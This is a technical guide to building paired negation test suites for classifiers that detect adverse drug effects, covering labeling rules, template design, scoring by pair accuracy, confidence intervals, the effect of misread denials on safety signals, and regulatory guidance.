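The labeling rule should specify whether timing alone links an effect to a drug, because otherwise two careful readers can disagree about "insomnia since starting prednisone". It should also cover suspected effects, other people's reactions, reactions from years ago and effects that the patient welcomes. It helps to write an example of each before writing any test sentences.

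A tester evaluating a finished model should start from the rule used to label its training data. Otherwise, a difference in labeling rules will look like a reading error. If the model's users need a different rule, the tester can score the model under both and report the difference.

In the examples below, a sentence is labeled "ADE" if the writer reports having the effect and connects it to the drug. The phrase "on prednisone" is enough of a connection. Any other sentence is labeled "no ADE".

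### Choose drugs and effects

The effect should not be a symptom of the illness the drug treats. MacPhail and colleagues included insomnia among the effects they paired with antidepressants, but depression also causes insomnia, so a sentence about insomnia on Zoloft can be ambiguous. Prednisone, a steroid used for asthma and other inflammatory conditions, is a better drug to pair with insomnia.

The list should include both common and rare effects of the drug, to test whether a strong association between drug and effect makes the classifier more likely to misread a denial. It should also include effects that people describe with negations, such as being unable to sleep.

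Patients' own phrases make the test sentences more realistic, but automatic selection can leave out obvious ones. MacPhail and colleagues used a program to pick short noun phrases from patients' descriptions of side effects. The program found 1,227 phrases but rejected "heartburn" because it had misidentified the word's part of speech. Someone should check the list for missing common effects.

The test suite also needs a variety of drug names. In MacPhail and colleagues' training posts, the exact spelling "cymbalta" appeared 451 times, "Effexor XR" appeared 13 times and "effexorxr" never appeared. XLM-RoBERTa's results varied slightly between names.

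The tester should also run each effect in a report that affirms it, such as "Prednisone gave me insomnia", and score the effects the model misses in these reports as a separate group.

### Write the pairs

The table gives eight sentences about prednisone and insomnia, arranged in four pairs.

| Pair | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| List | "No nausea, headache or insomnia on prednisone." | no ADE |
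| List | "No nausea or headache, just insomnia on prednisone." | ADE |
| Scope | "Prednisone didn't give me insomnia, so I'm staying on it." | no ADE |
| Scope | "Prednisone gave me insomnia, so I'm not staying on it." | ADE |
| Cause | "My insomnia isn't from the prednisone, it's from the night shifts." | no ADE |
| Cause | "My insomnia isn't from the night shifts, it's from the prednisone." | ADE |
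| Negative wording | "I've never been unable to sleep on prednisone." | no ADE |
| Negative wording | "I've often been unable to sleep on prednisone." | ADE |

All four "ADE" sentences are control sentences because each contains a negation cue. A pair can expose a model that treats every "no" as a denial only if both sentences contain a cue. Such a model would correctly label both "No insomnia on prednisone" and "Insomnia on prednisone", so that pair would not reveal the shortcut.

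The cause pair is the strictest of the four. Its two sentences contain the same words in a different order, so a model that only counts words must give them the same label. The scope pair is less strict because moving the "not" also changes the form of the verb.

The list pair would expose an error in the 2001 version of NegEx. Only four tokens separate "No" from "insomnia" in the second sentence, so NegEx would mark "insomnia" as negated and miss the ADE.

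A full suite also needs pairs that test whether the writer has taken the drug, such as "Not on prednisone yet and the insomnia is awful" (no ADE) and "Not a week on prednisone yet and the insomnia is awful" (ADE). Speculation, as in "Prednisone might be giving me insomnia", needs its own group because the right label depends on what the software is for.

For an extraction model, the tester also records which words the model should mark. In the second list sentence, it should mark "insomnia" but not "nausea" or "headache".

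Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the sentences without looking at any model's answers. A writer who keeps changing sentences until a model fails ends up testing that model's particular weaknesses, which is a poor basis for comparing it with other models. Gardner and colleagues allow trying a few early examples on a model to decide which forms deserve attention. They also advise recording the form of each edit as it is made, so that the tester can later break down the errors by form.

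### Vary the wording

The tester can turn each pair into a pair of templates by replacing the drug and the effect with slots. Each form needs many different templates, because one wording can give a misleading result.

*CXR-ContraBench* shows a model a chest X-ray with a visible finding and asks which finding is present. The options are the finding, its negation ("No consolidation", for example) and a different finding. On 235 such questions, MedGemma-4B was right 31% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 30%. Each chose the negated option 153 times. The next table shows how often the models chose the negated option when the researchers reworded it.

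| Wording of the negated option | MedGemma-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "No X" | 153 | 153 |
| "Absence of X" | 178 | 140 |
| "X is not present" | 124 | 188 |
| "No evidence of X" | 215 | 168 |
| "Clear of X" | 214 | 132 |

Qwen and MedGemma look equally bad with the original wording. With "X is not present", Qwen makes 64 more of these errors than MedGemma, and with "No evidence of X" it makes 47 fewer. Someone who tested only one wording could therefore have concluded that Qwen was better, that MedGemma was better, or that they were equally bad.

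Templates for patients' messages should include informal cues such as "zero", "nada" and "didnt", along with the suffix "-free" and negative prefixes. They should also vary where the negation appears in the sentence.

How a tester presents the sentences can also affect accuracy. In a related set of 507 *CXR-ContraBench* questions about absent findings, the correct answer was always in the same position. Shuffling the options raised MedGemma's accuracy from 24% to 47%. A tester should therefore give a language model each ADE sentence in a separate prompt, without the other sentence in the pair.

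### Check that negation causes the errors

A model may fail on a denial because it flags every sentence that mentions prednisone, or because it handles short sentences badly. Three benchmarks that match medical images with text use different comparisons to isolate the effect of negation.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples based on photographs, videos and medical images. It includes an affirmative control task for chest X-rays, in which a model chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung). In the negation task, the model chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Performance fell by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH, both medical models.

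Some of the drop in this comparison may be unrelated to the word "not", because telling two conditions apart is a different visual task from deciding whether one is present.

NegBench's results on photographs are easier to interpret. CLIP, a general model for matching images with text, chose among four descriptions of each photograph. On one collection, it was right 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative and 3% when it was negative. Guessing would give 25%, so the errors were systematic. If CLIP ignores "not", it will consistently match a picture of a dog with the wrong description, "This image does not include a dog".

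For MedNeg-Bench, Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026, *NAST*) built 6,965 pairs of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The two versions in each pair are worded differently but meant to have the same meaning. One uses phrases such as "no cardiomegaly" (no enlargement of the heart), and the other uses "normal heart size". Both have the same correct answer, so a model that understands the two phrases should do equally well on each version.

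All seven medical models in the study did worse on the negated version. For CLIP, the gap was 15.4 percentage points. Abbasi and colleagues reduced it to 2.8 points by fine-tuning CLIP on X-ray descriptions that contain negations, with the largest changes in the layers that contributed most to how it handles negation.

Some of the gap may arise because the paired phrases are not exactly equivalent. For example, "clear lung parenchyma" (clear lung tissue) replaces "no consolidation" but also rules out other abnormalities, and this extra information could make the affirmative version easier to classify.

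The same comparison works for side effects. "No insomnia on prednisone" and "Slept fine on prednisone" are both "no ADE". If a model flags only the first, it has probably reacted to "insomnia" and ignored the "No". Prednisone appears in both sentences, so it does not explain the difference.

*CXR-ContraBench* removes the negated option to test its effect. On 210 matched questions, this raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 30% to 57%, so the negated option caused many of its errors. But the model still got 43% of the questions wrong without that option. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62% to 46%, possibly because it had been using the negated option as a clue to which finding the question was about.

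### Decide how to produce the sentences

A team can build the test suite by editing real messages, filling templates, generating pairs with a language model, or collecting real denials. The costs and error rates in the table come from the studies that used each method, so they are only rough guides.

| Method | Realism | Cost | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People edit real texts | Good, though some edits sound forced | 1 to 3 minutes per edit for most of Gardner and colleagues' tasks | Few if others review the edits; the NADE volunteers dropped 7 of 260 |
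| Templates | Often stiff, with some odd combinations | Very low per sentence; 15 templates gave MacPhail and colleagues 1,125 sentences | Rare but repeated; one wrong template label spoils 75 sentences |
| A language model rewrites texts | Fluent, but often tidier than real messages | Low, plus the cost of checking | 5 of 100 MedNeg-Bench questions had a problem |
| People collect real denials | Best | High; the NADE volunteers read about 53 tweets for each denial they kept | Few if all readers must agree |

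Real denials are the best test of how a classifier will perform in use, but they don't come paired with sentences that have the opposite label. A team can build realistic pairs by collecting real denials and real control sentences, then having people edit a copy of each to reverse its label. Templates can then extend the suite to more drugs and effects.

Language models are most useful for producing alternative wordings. Gardner and colleagues warn that edits that change the correct label are hard to automate, because the program usually has to be able to do the task already. This was less of a problem for MedNeg-Bench, because the researchers gave GPT-5.1, which wrote the questions, the correct values for each finding and a list of approved replacement phrases. Even so, about 8% of the questions failed the automatic checks on the first attempt, and the researchers had to regenerate them.

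A tester should not evaluate a model on sentences it wrote. Its own phrasing may be unusually easy for it to classify, and if it misreads a form of negation, it may write wrong labels and then be scored as correct for repeating the error.

### Have people check labels and naturalness

At least two people who did not write the sentences should label them. They should see the sentences one at a time, in random order, because a reader who sees both members of a pair can guess that their labels differ. They should also say whether a patient could plausibly have written each sentence. Someone with clinical training should label the sentences that deny a cause.

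If the readers disagree about a sentence, the writer should repair or drop the whole pair. The five faulty questions in the MedNeg-Bench sample were mostly ambiguous rather than plainly wrong. For example, "A and B without C" can take some effort to parse.

Even a few labeling errors lower measured accuracy more on pairs than on single sentences. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect model will match both labels in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of pairs. The readers' pair accuracy is therefore a realistic upper limit for the models.

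### Keep the suite out of training

A model can learn the format of a test without learning to read negation. *CXR-ContraBench* reports that MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both scored 100% on its test questions after fine-tuning on 4,000 questions in the same format but based on different patients. The paper cautions that these scores don't prove understanding, because a model could have learned surface rules instead, such as avoiding options that start with "No" when the question asks which finding is present, and choosing the name of the finding when the question asks which is absent.

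NegBench also reports a problem with ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions that all followed one pattern. ConCLIP learned to recognise the pattern, so it could separate negated captions from affirmative ones, but it did not learn what each caption denied. It gave nearly the same vector to every negated caption, whatever object the caption named.

If a team wants to train on some of its pairs, it should divide them into training and test sets by template rather than by sentence. "No nausea, headache or insomnia on prednisone" is hardly a new test for a model trained on "No nausea, headache or rash on amoxicillin", because both sentences follow the same template. Both members of a pair must also go in the same set.

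Published test suites can end up in the training data of later language models. A team can guard against this by publishing the procedure and some example pairs and keeping the rest private. Comparing a new model's results on the public and private pairs would also show whether it does unexpectedly better on the public ones.

### Score both members together

Three measures describe how a model did:

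- False-positive rate on denials = denials labelled "ADE" / all denials
- Recall on control sentences = controls labelled "ADE" / all controls
- Pair accuracy = pairs with both labels right / all pairs

Suppose we run three models on the prednisone test. The first labels a sentence "ADE" whenever it names an effect, regardless of wording. The second labels a sentence "no ADE" whenever it contains a negation cue, including a prefix such as "un-". The third labels every sentence correctly.

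| Model | False-positive rate, denials | Recall, controls | Accuracy, all sentences | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ADE" at any effect | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| "No ADE" at any cue | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Reads correctly | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Of the three measures, only pair accuracy separates the correct reader from both crude models. The false-positive rate and recall each give one crude model the same score as the correct reader.

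Plain accuracy also ranks the correct model first, but a crude model's score depends on the mix of sentences. On MacPhail and colleagues' mix of 825 denials and 300 controls, the model that reacts to any cue would reach 73% accuracy by labelling every sentence a denial, while its pair accuracy would still be zero.

Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, so both crude models do worse than chance. Pair accuracy far below 25% means the model is giving both members of a pair the same label, which is a different problem from being unsure.

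Failed pairs can show which shortcut a model is using. If it labels both members "ADE", it is probably ignoring the negation. If it labels both "no ADE", it may be treating the cue as a denial, or it may not recognise the effect. The plain reports can help to distinguish these two causes. A model should rarely get both labels the wrong way round, so a group of such pairs is a good reason to check for accidentally swapped labels.

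### Estimate pair accuracy from separate pass rates

Published results often include one pass rate for denials and another for controls, but not a list of the sentences the model failed. Even so, the two rates limit the range of possible pair accuracies.

If each denial is paired with one control, and a model passes a share p of the denials and a share q of the controls, its pair accuracy is at most the smaller of p and q, because passing a pair requires passing both items. Pair accuracy is lowest when no two failures fall in the same pair. Failed denials then rule out a share 1 − p of the pairs and failed controls rule out another 1 − q, leaving p + q − 1. If that number is negative, the minimum is zero.

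max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(p, q)

| Model | Denials passed | Controls passed | Possible pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioRedditBERT | 92% | 60% | 52% to 60% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 94% | 41% | 35% to 41% |

MacPhail and colleagues did not pair their sentences, so these ranges show what the same pass rates would imply for a paired suite. The ranges don't overlap, so BioRedditBERT would score higher however its failures were distributed across the pairs.

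The true values would probably be near the lower ends. If r is the share of pairs in which the model gets both members wrong, then

pair accuracy = p + q − 1 + r

A model gets both sentences in a good minimal pair wrong only if it flags the denial and misses the report, even though the sentences are nearly the same. A model that relies on a shortcut usually gives both sentences the same label, so it labels exactly one correctly.

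Results on two of Gardner and colleagues' tasks support this. For statements about a claim, the formula gives a minimum consistency of 76.0%, and the model's actual consistency was 78.8%. For film reviews, actual consistency was 77.8%, slightly below the calculated minimum of 78.0%, probably because the published accuracy on the originals includes reviews that have no edited version.

The bounds are narrow for BioRedditBERT and XLM-RoBERTa because both models passed almost all the denials. They are much less useful for a model with middling results. If a model passes 70% of the items on each side of the pairs, its pair accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and calculating the exact figure requires the individual answers.

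### Count templates, not sentences

MacPhail and colleagues made 75 sentences from each template, but a model's results on those sentences are not independent. If a model misreads "That's not true, I took zoloft and encountered acid reflux", it will probably misread the same sentence with "stiff shoulders" in place of "acid reflux".

Suppose a model passes 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the sentences from four control templates. These rates are invented, but they average 60%, the same as BioRedditBERT's result. Treating the 300 sentences as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 66%.

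A better method is to resample the templates:

1. Draw four templates at random from the four, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the pass rate over all the sentences from the templates drawn.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With the invented numbers, the range is about 35% to 85%, and the 300 sentences are about as informative as 13 independent ones. Even this range may be too narrow, because four templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary.

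In a paired suite, each draw should take both templates in a pair and all their sentences, so that partners stay together. Errors may also cluster by effect, since the same effects appear in every template. The tester can repeat the procedure, drawing effects instead of templates, and report the wider of the two ranges.

Resampling in groups can make little difference when the groups are small. *CXR-ContraBench* took 507 questions from 132 patient studies, fewer than four per study on average, and resampling whole studies widened the typical confidence interval only from 7.8 to 8.2 points. The interval could widen much more with 75 questions per group. A team with limited time will learn more from 40 templates with five fillings each than from four templates with 50 each.

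To compare two models on the same suite, the tester should look at the pairs that only one of them passes. Suppose there are 16 such pairs, and one model passes 12 and the other passes four. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. This calculation assumes the 16 pairs come from different templates.

A perfect score needs the same care. If a model's true failure rate is f, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

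f = 3 / n

After 100 independent tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests with no failures.

Again, n should be the number of templates. MacPhail and colleagues' 825 denials came from 11 templates, so a model that passed them all could still fail up to 24% of similar templates. Using n = 825 would instead suggest a failure rate below 0.4%. When n is this small, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better than 3/n. By this formula, the imaginary model that read all four prednisone pairs correctly could still fail up to 53% of similar pairs.

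These limits apply only to the kinds of sentence in the suite. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can reveal a model's errors but can't confirm that the model gets every nearby case right, because nobody can write every possible variation. If no template uses "zero" as a cue, even a perfect score on thousands of test sentences is no evidence that the model can read "zero insomnia on prednisone".

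## What negation errors do to drug-safety monitoring and patient care

A team can't judge from a pass rate alone how much harm a model's remaining errors will do. Scaboro and colleagues, MacPhail and colleagues, and Weng and colleagues scored their models' output but didn't trace any errors to a changed safety signal, patient record or treatment decision. Singh came a little closer by showing that false denials lowered the score a diagnosis program gave to the correct disease, but the program was experimental and worked on published cases. Claims about harm therefore rest mostly on reasoning from error rates.

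### A misread denial in maternity notes

One study shows a misread denial in a tool that produced published results, though the study was about bias rather than drug safety. In *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors*, Tabaie, Thomas and colleagues (2025) searched the notes of 9,302 women who gave birth at two hospitals in Washington, DC, for words such as "combative", "agitated" and "noncompliant". They wanted to know whether doctors used such words more for some groups of patients than for others. Two reviewers labelled 1,874 sentences containing these words. The team then trained a simple statistical classifier on 80% of them to separate real negative descriptions from harmless uses.

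In the held-out test sentences, the classifier flagged "no anxiety, depression, or agitation" as a negative description of the patient, but the phrase is a routine list of denied symptoms. Agitation can be a sign of low blood sugar or an adverse drug effect, so a doctor has good reason to record its absence.

Errors of this kind seem to have been rare in the test. The classifier had 95% precision and 61% recall, which implies that it flagged about 20 of roughly 375 sentences, got one or two of those wrong, and missed about a dozen real descriptions. Many of the misses involved compliance, such as a doctor's note doubting a patient's report that she was taking her medicines. Tabaie and colleagues conclude that the classifier probably undercounts negative descriptions.

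The test may still overstate the classifier's precision. Before choosing sentences to label, the researchers set aside those that repeated many times, and routine denials tend to repeat. If the classifier later had to label those sentences too, its precision on them could have been lower.

Tabaie and colleagues used the classifier's output to calculate that Black patients had about twice White patients' odds of a negative description (adjusted odds ratio 2.05). One flagged sentence was enough to count a patient as negatively described. If misread denials were equally common in all groups, they would pull this ratio towards 1 and hide part of a real difference. If doctors wrote "no agitation" more often about one group, the same errors would inflate that group's odds. The paper doesn't test either possibility, so we can't tell whether misread denials changed the result, and there is no sign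 that they changed anyone's record or care.

### Precision depends on how many denials there are

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to search 1,000 notes for reports of nausea. Fifty notes report it, 400 deny it and 550 don't mention it. The classifier finds 90% of the reports, or 45, and makes no mistakes on the 550 notes that don't mention nausea. If it misreads 2% of the denials, it adds eight false positives, and its precision is 45/53, or 85%. If it misreads 10%, it adds 40, and its precision is 45/85, or 53%.

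In general, if A notes affirm the effect and D notes deny it, and the classifier has recall r and misreads a share m of the denials, then

Precision = (r × A) / (r × A + m × D)

The next table keeps the 50 reports and the 90% recall and changes the number of denials.

| Denials per 1,000 notes | Precision, 2% misread | Precision, 10% misread | Precision, all misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 98% |
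| 50 | 98% | 90% | 47% |
| 400 | 85% | 53% | 10% |

For 90% precision with 400 denials, the classifier can misread only five of them, or 1.25%. BERT did about that well on the Taiwanese radiology reports, but only after training on thousands of marked negations from the same hospital group.

Tweets are close to the top row, since MacPhail and colleagues found one negation in a random sample of 1,000. In 1,000 tweets, a classifier like theirs would find about 60 of the 88 ADE posts and raise about 23 false alarms unrelated to negation, for a precision of 72%. Misreading the one denial as well would lower that to 71%. A team could use this classifier on tweets for years without noticing that it misreads denials, then move it to clinic notes and find that most of its alerts are wrong.

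The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) brings together regulators, drug companies and academics to write guidance on drug safety. In *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), CIOMS warns that adding extra cases of the target event to a test set makes precision look too high, because such events are rarer in real use. Adding extra denials makes precision look too low. NADE, where 16% of the test tweets are denials, therefore understates the precision a model would have on ordinary tweets, while a test set with almost no denials overstates the precision it would have in a clinic.

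CIOMS also describes a way to measure precision directly with little manual work. The model runs on a random sample of real texts, and people label only the ones it flags. At the hospital in the example, they would read 53 to 85 notes out of 1,000. This method can't measure recall, because nobody reads the notes the model didn't flag.

### How misread denials can create a false signal

A safety signal is evidence strong enough to justify a closer look at whether a drug causes an effect. Teams that work from reports or posts rarely know how many people took each drug, so they usually can't calculate how often it causes the effect. Instead, they compare the share of reports that mention the effect across drugs. One common measure is the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which uses four counts.

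| | Report the effect | Don't report the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about drug A | a | b |
| Posts about other drugs | c | d |

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d)

A value of 1 means the effect is no more common in posts about drug A than in posts about other drugs. Teams often treat the ratio as a signal if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 1.

In an invented example, drug A has 1,000 posts, of which 20 report hair loss and 80 deny it. Other drugs have 10,000 posts, of which 200 report hair loss and 100 deny it. The true odds ratio is (20/980) / (200/9,800), or 1. If a model misclassifies half of the denials as reports, the counts rise to 60 for drug A and 250 for the others, and the odds ratio becomes (60/940) / (250/9,750), or about 2.5.

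| Denials misread | Reports counted, drug A | Reports counted, other drugs | ROR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| 10% | 28 | 210 | 1.3 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| 50% | 60 | 250 | 2.5 | 1.9 to 3.3 |
| All | 100 | 300 | 3.6 | 2.8 to 4.6 |

The confidence interval does not correct for misread denials. It allows for chance in small counts, but misread denials make the counts larger, so the team becomes more certain of a wrong answer. A model that misreads only 10% of denials would not produce a signal in this example, but BERT's results on NADE suggest that an unrepaired model may misread far more.

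The false signal appears because people deny hair loss in 8% of the posts about drug A and only 1% of the other posts. If the share were 8% in both groups, misreading half of the denials would raise the rate of reported hair loss equally in both and leave the ratio at 1. But the same errors would also weaken a real signal. For a drug with 60 true reports in 1,000 posts, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.7.

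Denials probably cluster around particular drugs. After a news story links a drug to hair loss, people who take it may write that they haven't had any, and doctors ask most often about the effects they already know. Misread denials would then tend to produce signals that seem to confirm an existing suspicion. A team could check this by counting denials in the weeks before and after a safety warning.

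Anyone who read the 60 posts would find that 40 of them deny hair loss, and would probably drop the signal. In the process CIOMS describes, a signal goes through triage, validation and formal assessment before anyone acts on it. A false signal of this kind should therefore do little more than waste reviewers' time, unless the team has also handed those later steps to software that misreads the same posts.

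Missed reports affect the ratio much less if the model misses the same share of reports for every drug. If it misses half, the ratio of 3.1 barely changes, although its confidence interval widens.

### Which error is worse

This arithmetic supports Scaboro and colleagues' view that missed reports are acceptable on social media, where other posts are likely to repeat them, but not in a single patient's record. They add that false reports distract experts from useful ones.

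One of the paper's five authors worked for the drug company Bayer, and the other four worked at universities. A company has to record the ADEs it finds in posts, so its staff spend time on each false positive, but it sees no effect from a missed post. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but a regulator or a patient could reasonably weigh the two errors differently.

The argument is weakest for rare effects, which may be the main reason to read social media. Golder, O'Connor and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 60 studies that compared social media with another source, such as official reports. The pattern of effects was usually similar, though posts on social media tended to mention them less often. Social media was more useful for finding new or unexpected effects, sometimes earlier than other sources.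 Few posts will mention an effect that nobody expects, so if a model misses some, there may be no others to make up for them.

Suppose a rare effect appears in five posts, and the team investigates once the model has flagged three. Before any repair, EnDR-BERT had a recall of 73% on SNAX, which would give it an 87% chance of flagging at least three of the five posts. After both kinds of repair, its recall was 52%, which would reduce that chance to 54%. If the effect appeared in 50 posts, either version would almost certainly flag three. These figures assume that the model misses each post independently, so they are too optimistic if all five patients write "can't" and the model treats it as a denial.

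Many of the studies in the review, however, found that effects reported on social media were less serious than those in other sources, so a missed post often matters little. Golder and colleagues also quote the WEB-RADR project's conclusion that finding signals in Twitter and Facebook "performs poorly" and should not displace other safety work. If that is right, a team has good reason to limit the hours it spends on false positives. Golder and colleagues did not rate the quality of the 60 studies, so it is hard to say how much weight either finding deserves.

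CIOMS recommends setting the balance by what each kind of error costs, and points out that F1 treats the two as equally costly. A filter that deletes ADE mentions is then worth using only if

cost of a missed report × reports lost < cost of a false positive × false positives removed

On SNAX, adding filters to the trained EnDR-BERT removed about as many real ADEs as false positives. The filters would be worthwhile only if missing a real report did less harm than reading a false one. That assumption is hard to defend even for tweets, since a reviewer can recognise "no restless legs" as a denial in a few seconds.

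In a patient's record, false positives can harm the patient as well as waste time. If software turned "no rash on amoxicillin" into an allergy entry, later doctors might avoid the antibiotic that suits the patient best. If it missed the side effect in "can't sleep since starting prednisone", a doctor might prescribe sleeping tablets for insomnia caused by the prednisone. Both harms are plausible, but neither example is a documented case.

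### What repeated false alerts do to reviewers

At a precision of 53%, a reviewer discards nearly one alert for every real one. A simple word search can create a similar load. In the Taiwanese radiology reports, 39% of alert words were negated or irrelevant. Kim and colleagues reviewed studies that used language models to look for drug interactions and safety signals, and found that the models often caught most real problems but added many false ones for people to check. They don't attribute these errors to negation.

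The type of error may matter as much as the number of errors. CIOMS gives the example of software that removes names from case reports but misses a full name after "Mr". Users may stop trusting the software after a mistake that looks so trivial, even if its overall recall is excellent. An alert for nausea on a note that reads "no nausea" looks just as trivial. A reviewer who sees several such alerts a day could start to skim, and would then be more likely to dismiss a real report that contains a "no", such as "no longer able to keep food down".

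Removing most of the false alerts makes the remaining ones easier to miss, because people overlook very rare errors more often than frequent ones. A reviewer checking a model that is nearly always right may stop looking carefully enough to catch the few denials it misreads. Reviewers who read only what the model flags also can't correct the reports it misses.

A team could measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding known denials and known reports to their queue and counting how many they classify correctly. It could also have them read a small random sample of the texts that the model didn't flag. Together, these checks would measure the combined performance of the model and its reviewers, which affects the quality of the safety database more directly than the model's score alone.

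### What regulators ask for

The guidance of 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of broad principles. *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026), which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote with the FDA, lists ten in two pages, covering the whole life of a drug, including monitoring after it reaches the market. The eighth is that performance tests should use suitable data and measures, match the level of risk, and include the people who work with the software. Others are to define the software's use clearly, document data sources, and check the software repeatedly after it goes into service. When FDA (2026) announced the principles in January, it said they were meant to inform and promote the use of AI, including in pharmacovigilance.

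None of the ten principles mentions negation or calls for separate scores by type of wording. A company could still cite the eighth to justify scoring denials separately. If the notes it plans to search contain eight denials of an adverse effect for every report of one, a test set with hardly any denials is not suitable data under that principle.

CIOMS gives more detailed advice for models that find adverse events in free text. It recommends testing on reports that cover a range of drugs and effects, come from both patients and health professionals, and include the relevant languages, such as English or Japanese. It also recommends scoring subgroups separately and reading individual false positives and false negatives. Its chapter on testing doesn't name negation as something to vary.

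A team that followed this advice on clinic notes would probably find misread denials, because even 20 false positives should include several. It might find none in tweets, because a random sample would contain so few denials. CIOMS accepts that testers may need to add rare cases to a test set, as long as they allow for the effect on the scores. It also suggests keeping a set of inputs with known answers and running them each time the software changes. A paired negation suite would work well as this set, because an update that improves the overall F1 could still make the model worse at reading denials.

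The European Medicines Agency will write more specific guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance with its drug-safety committee, as a set of questions and answers, according to notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). The agency regards the CIOMS report as an important foundation. Companies at the meeting asked for templates, checklists and examples of acceptable validation. Regulators replied that "very detailed rules may not be feasible" because so much depends on how a company uses the software. They added that the company remains responsible for complying with the law.

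By June, the agency had sent out a survey to collect topics and expected to publish a draft for comment in spring 2027 (EMA, 2026). The agency chose the question-and-answer format partly so that it could add questions as new cases arise. A question about denied effects would fit that format, but someone would have to propose it. The companies' June list of priorities included validation and performance monitoring only in general terms.
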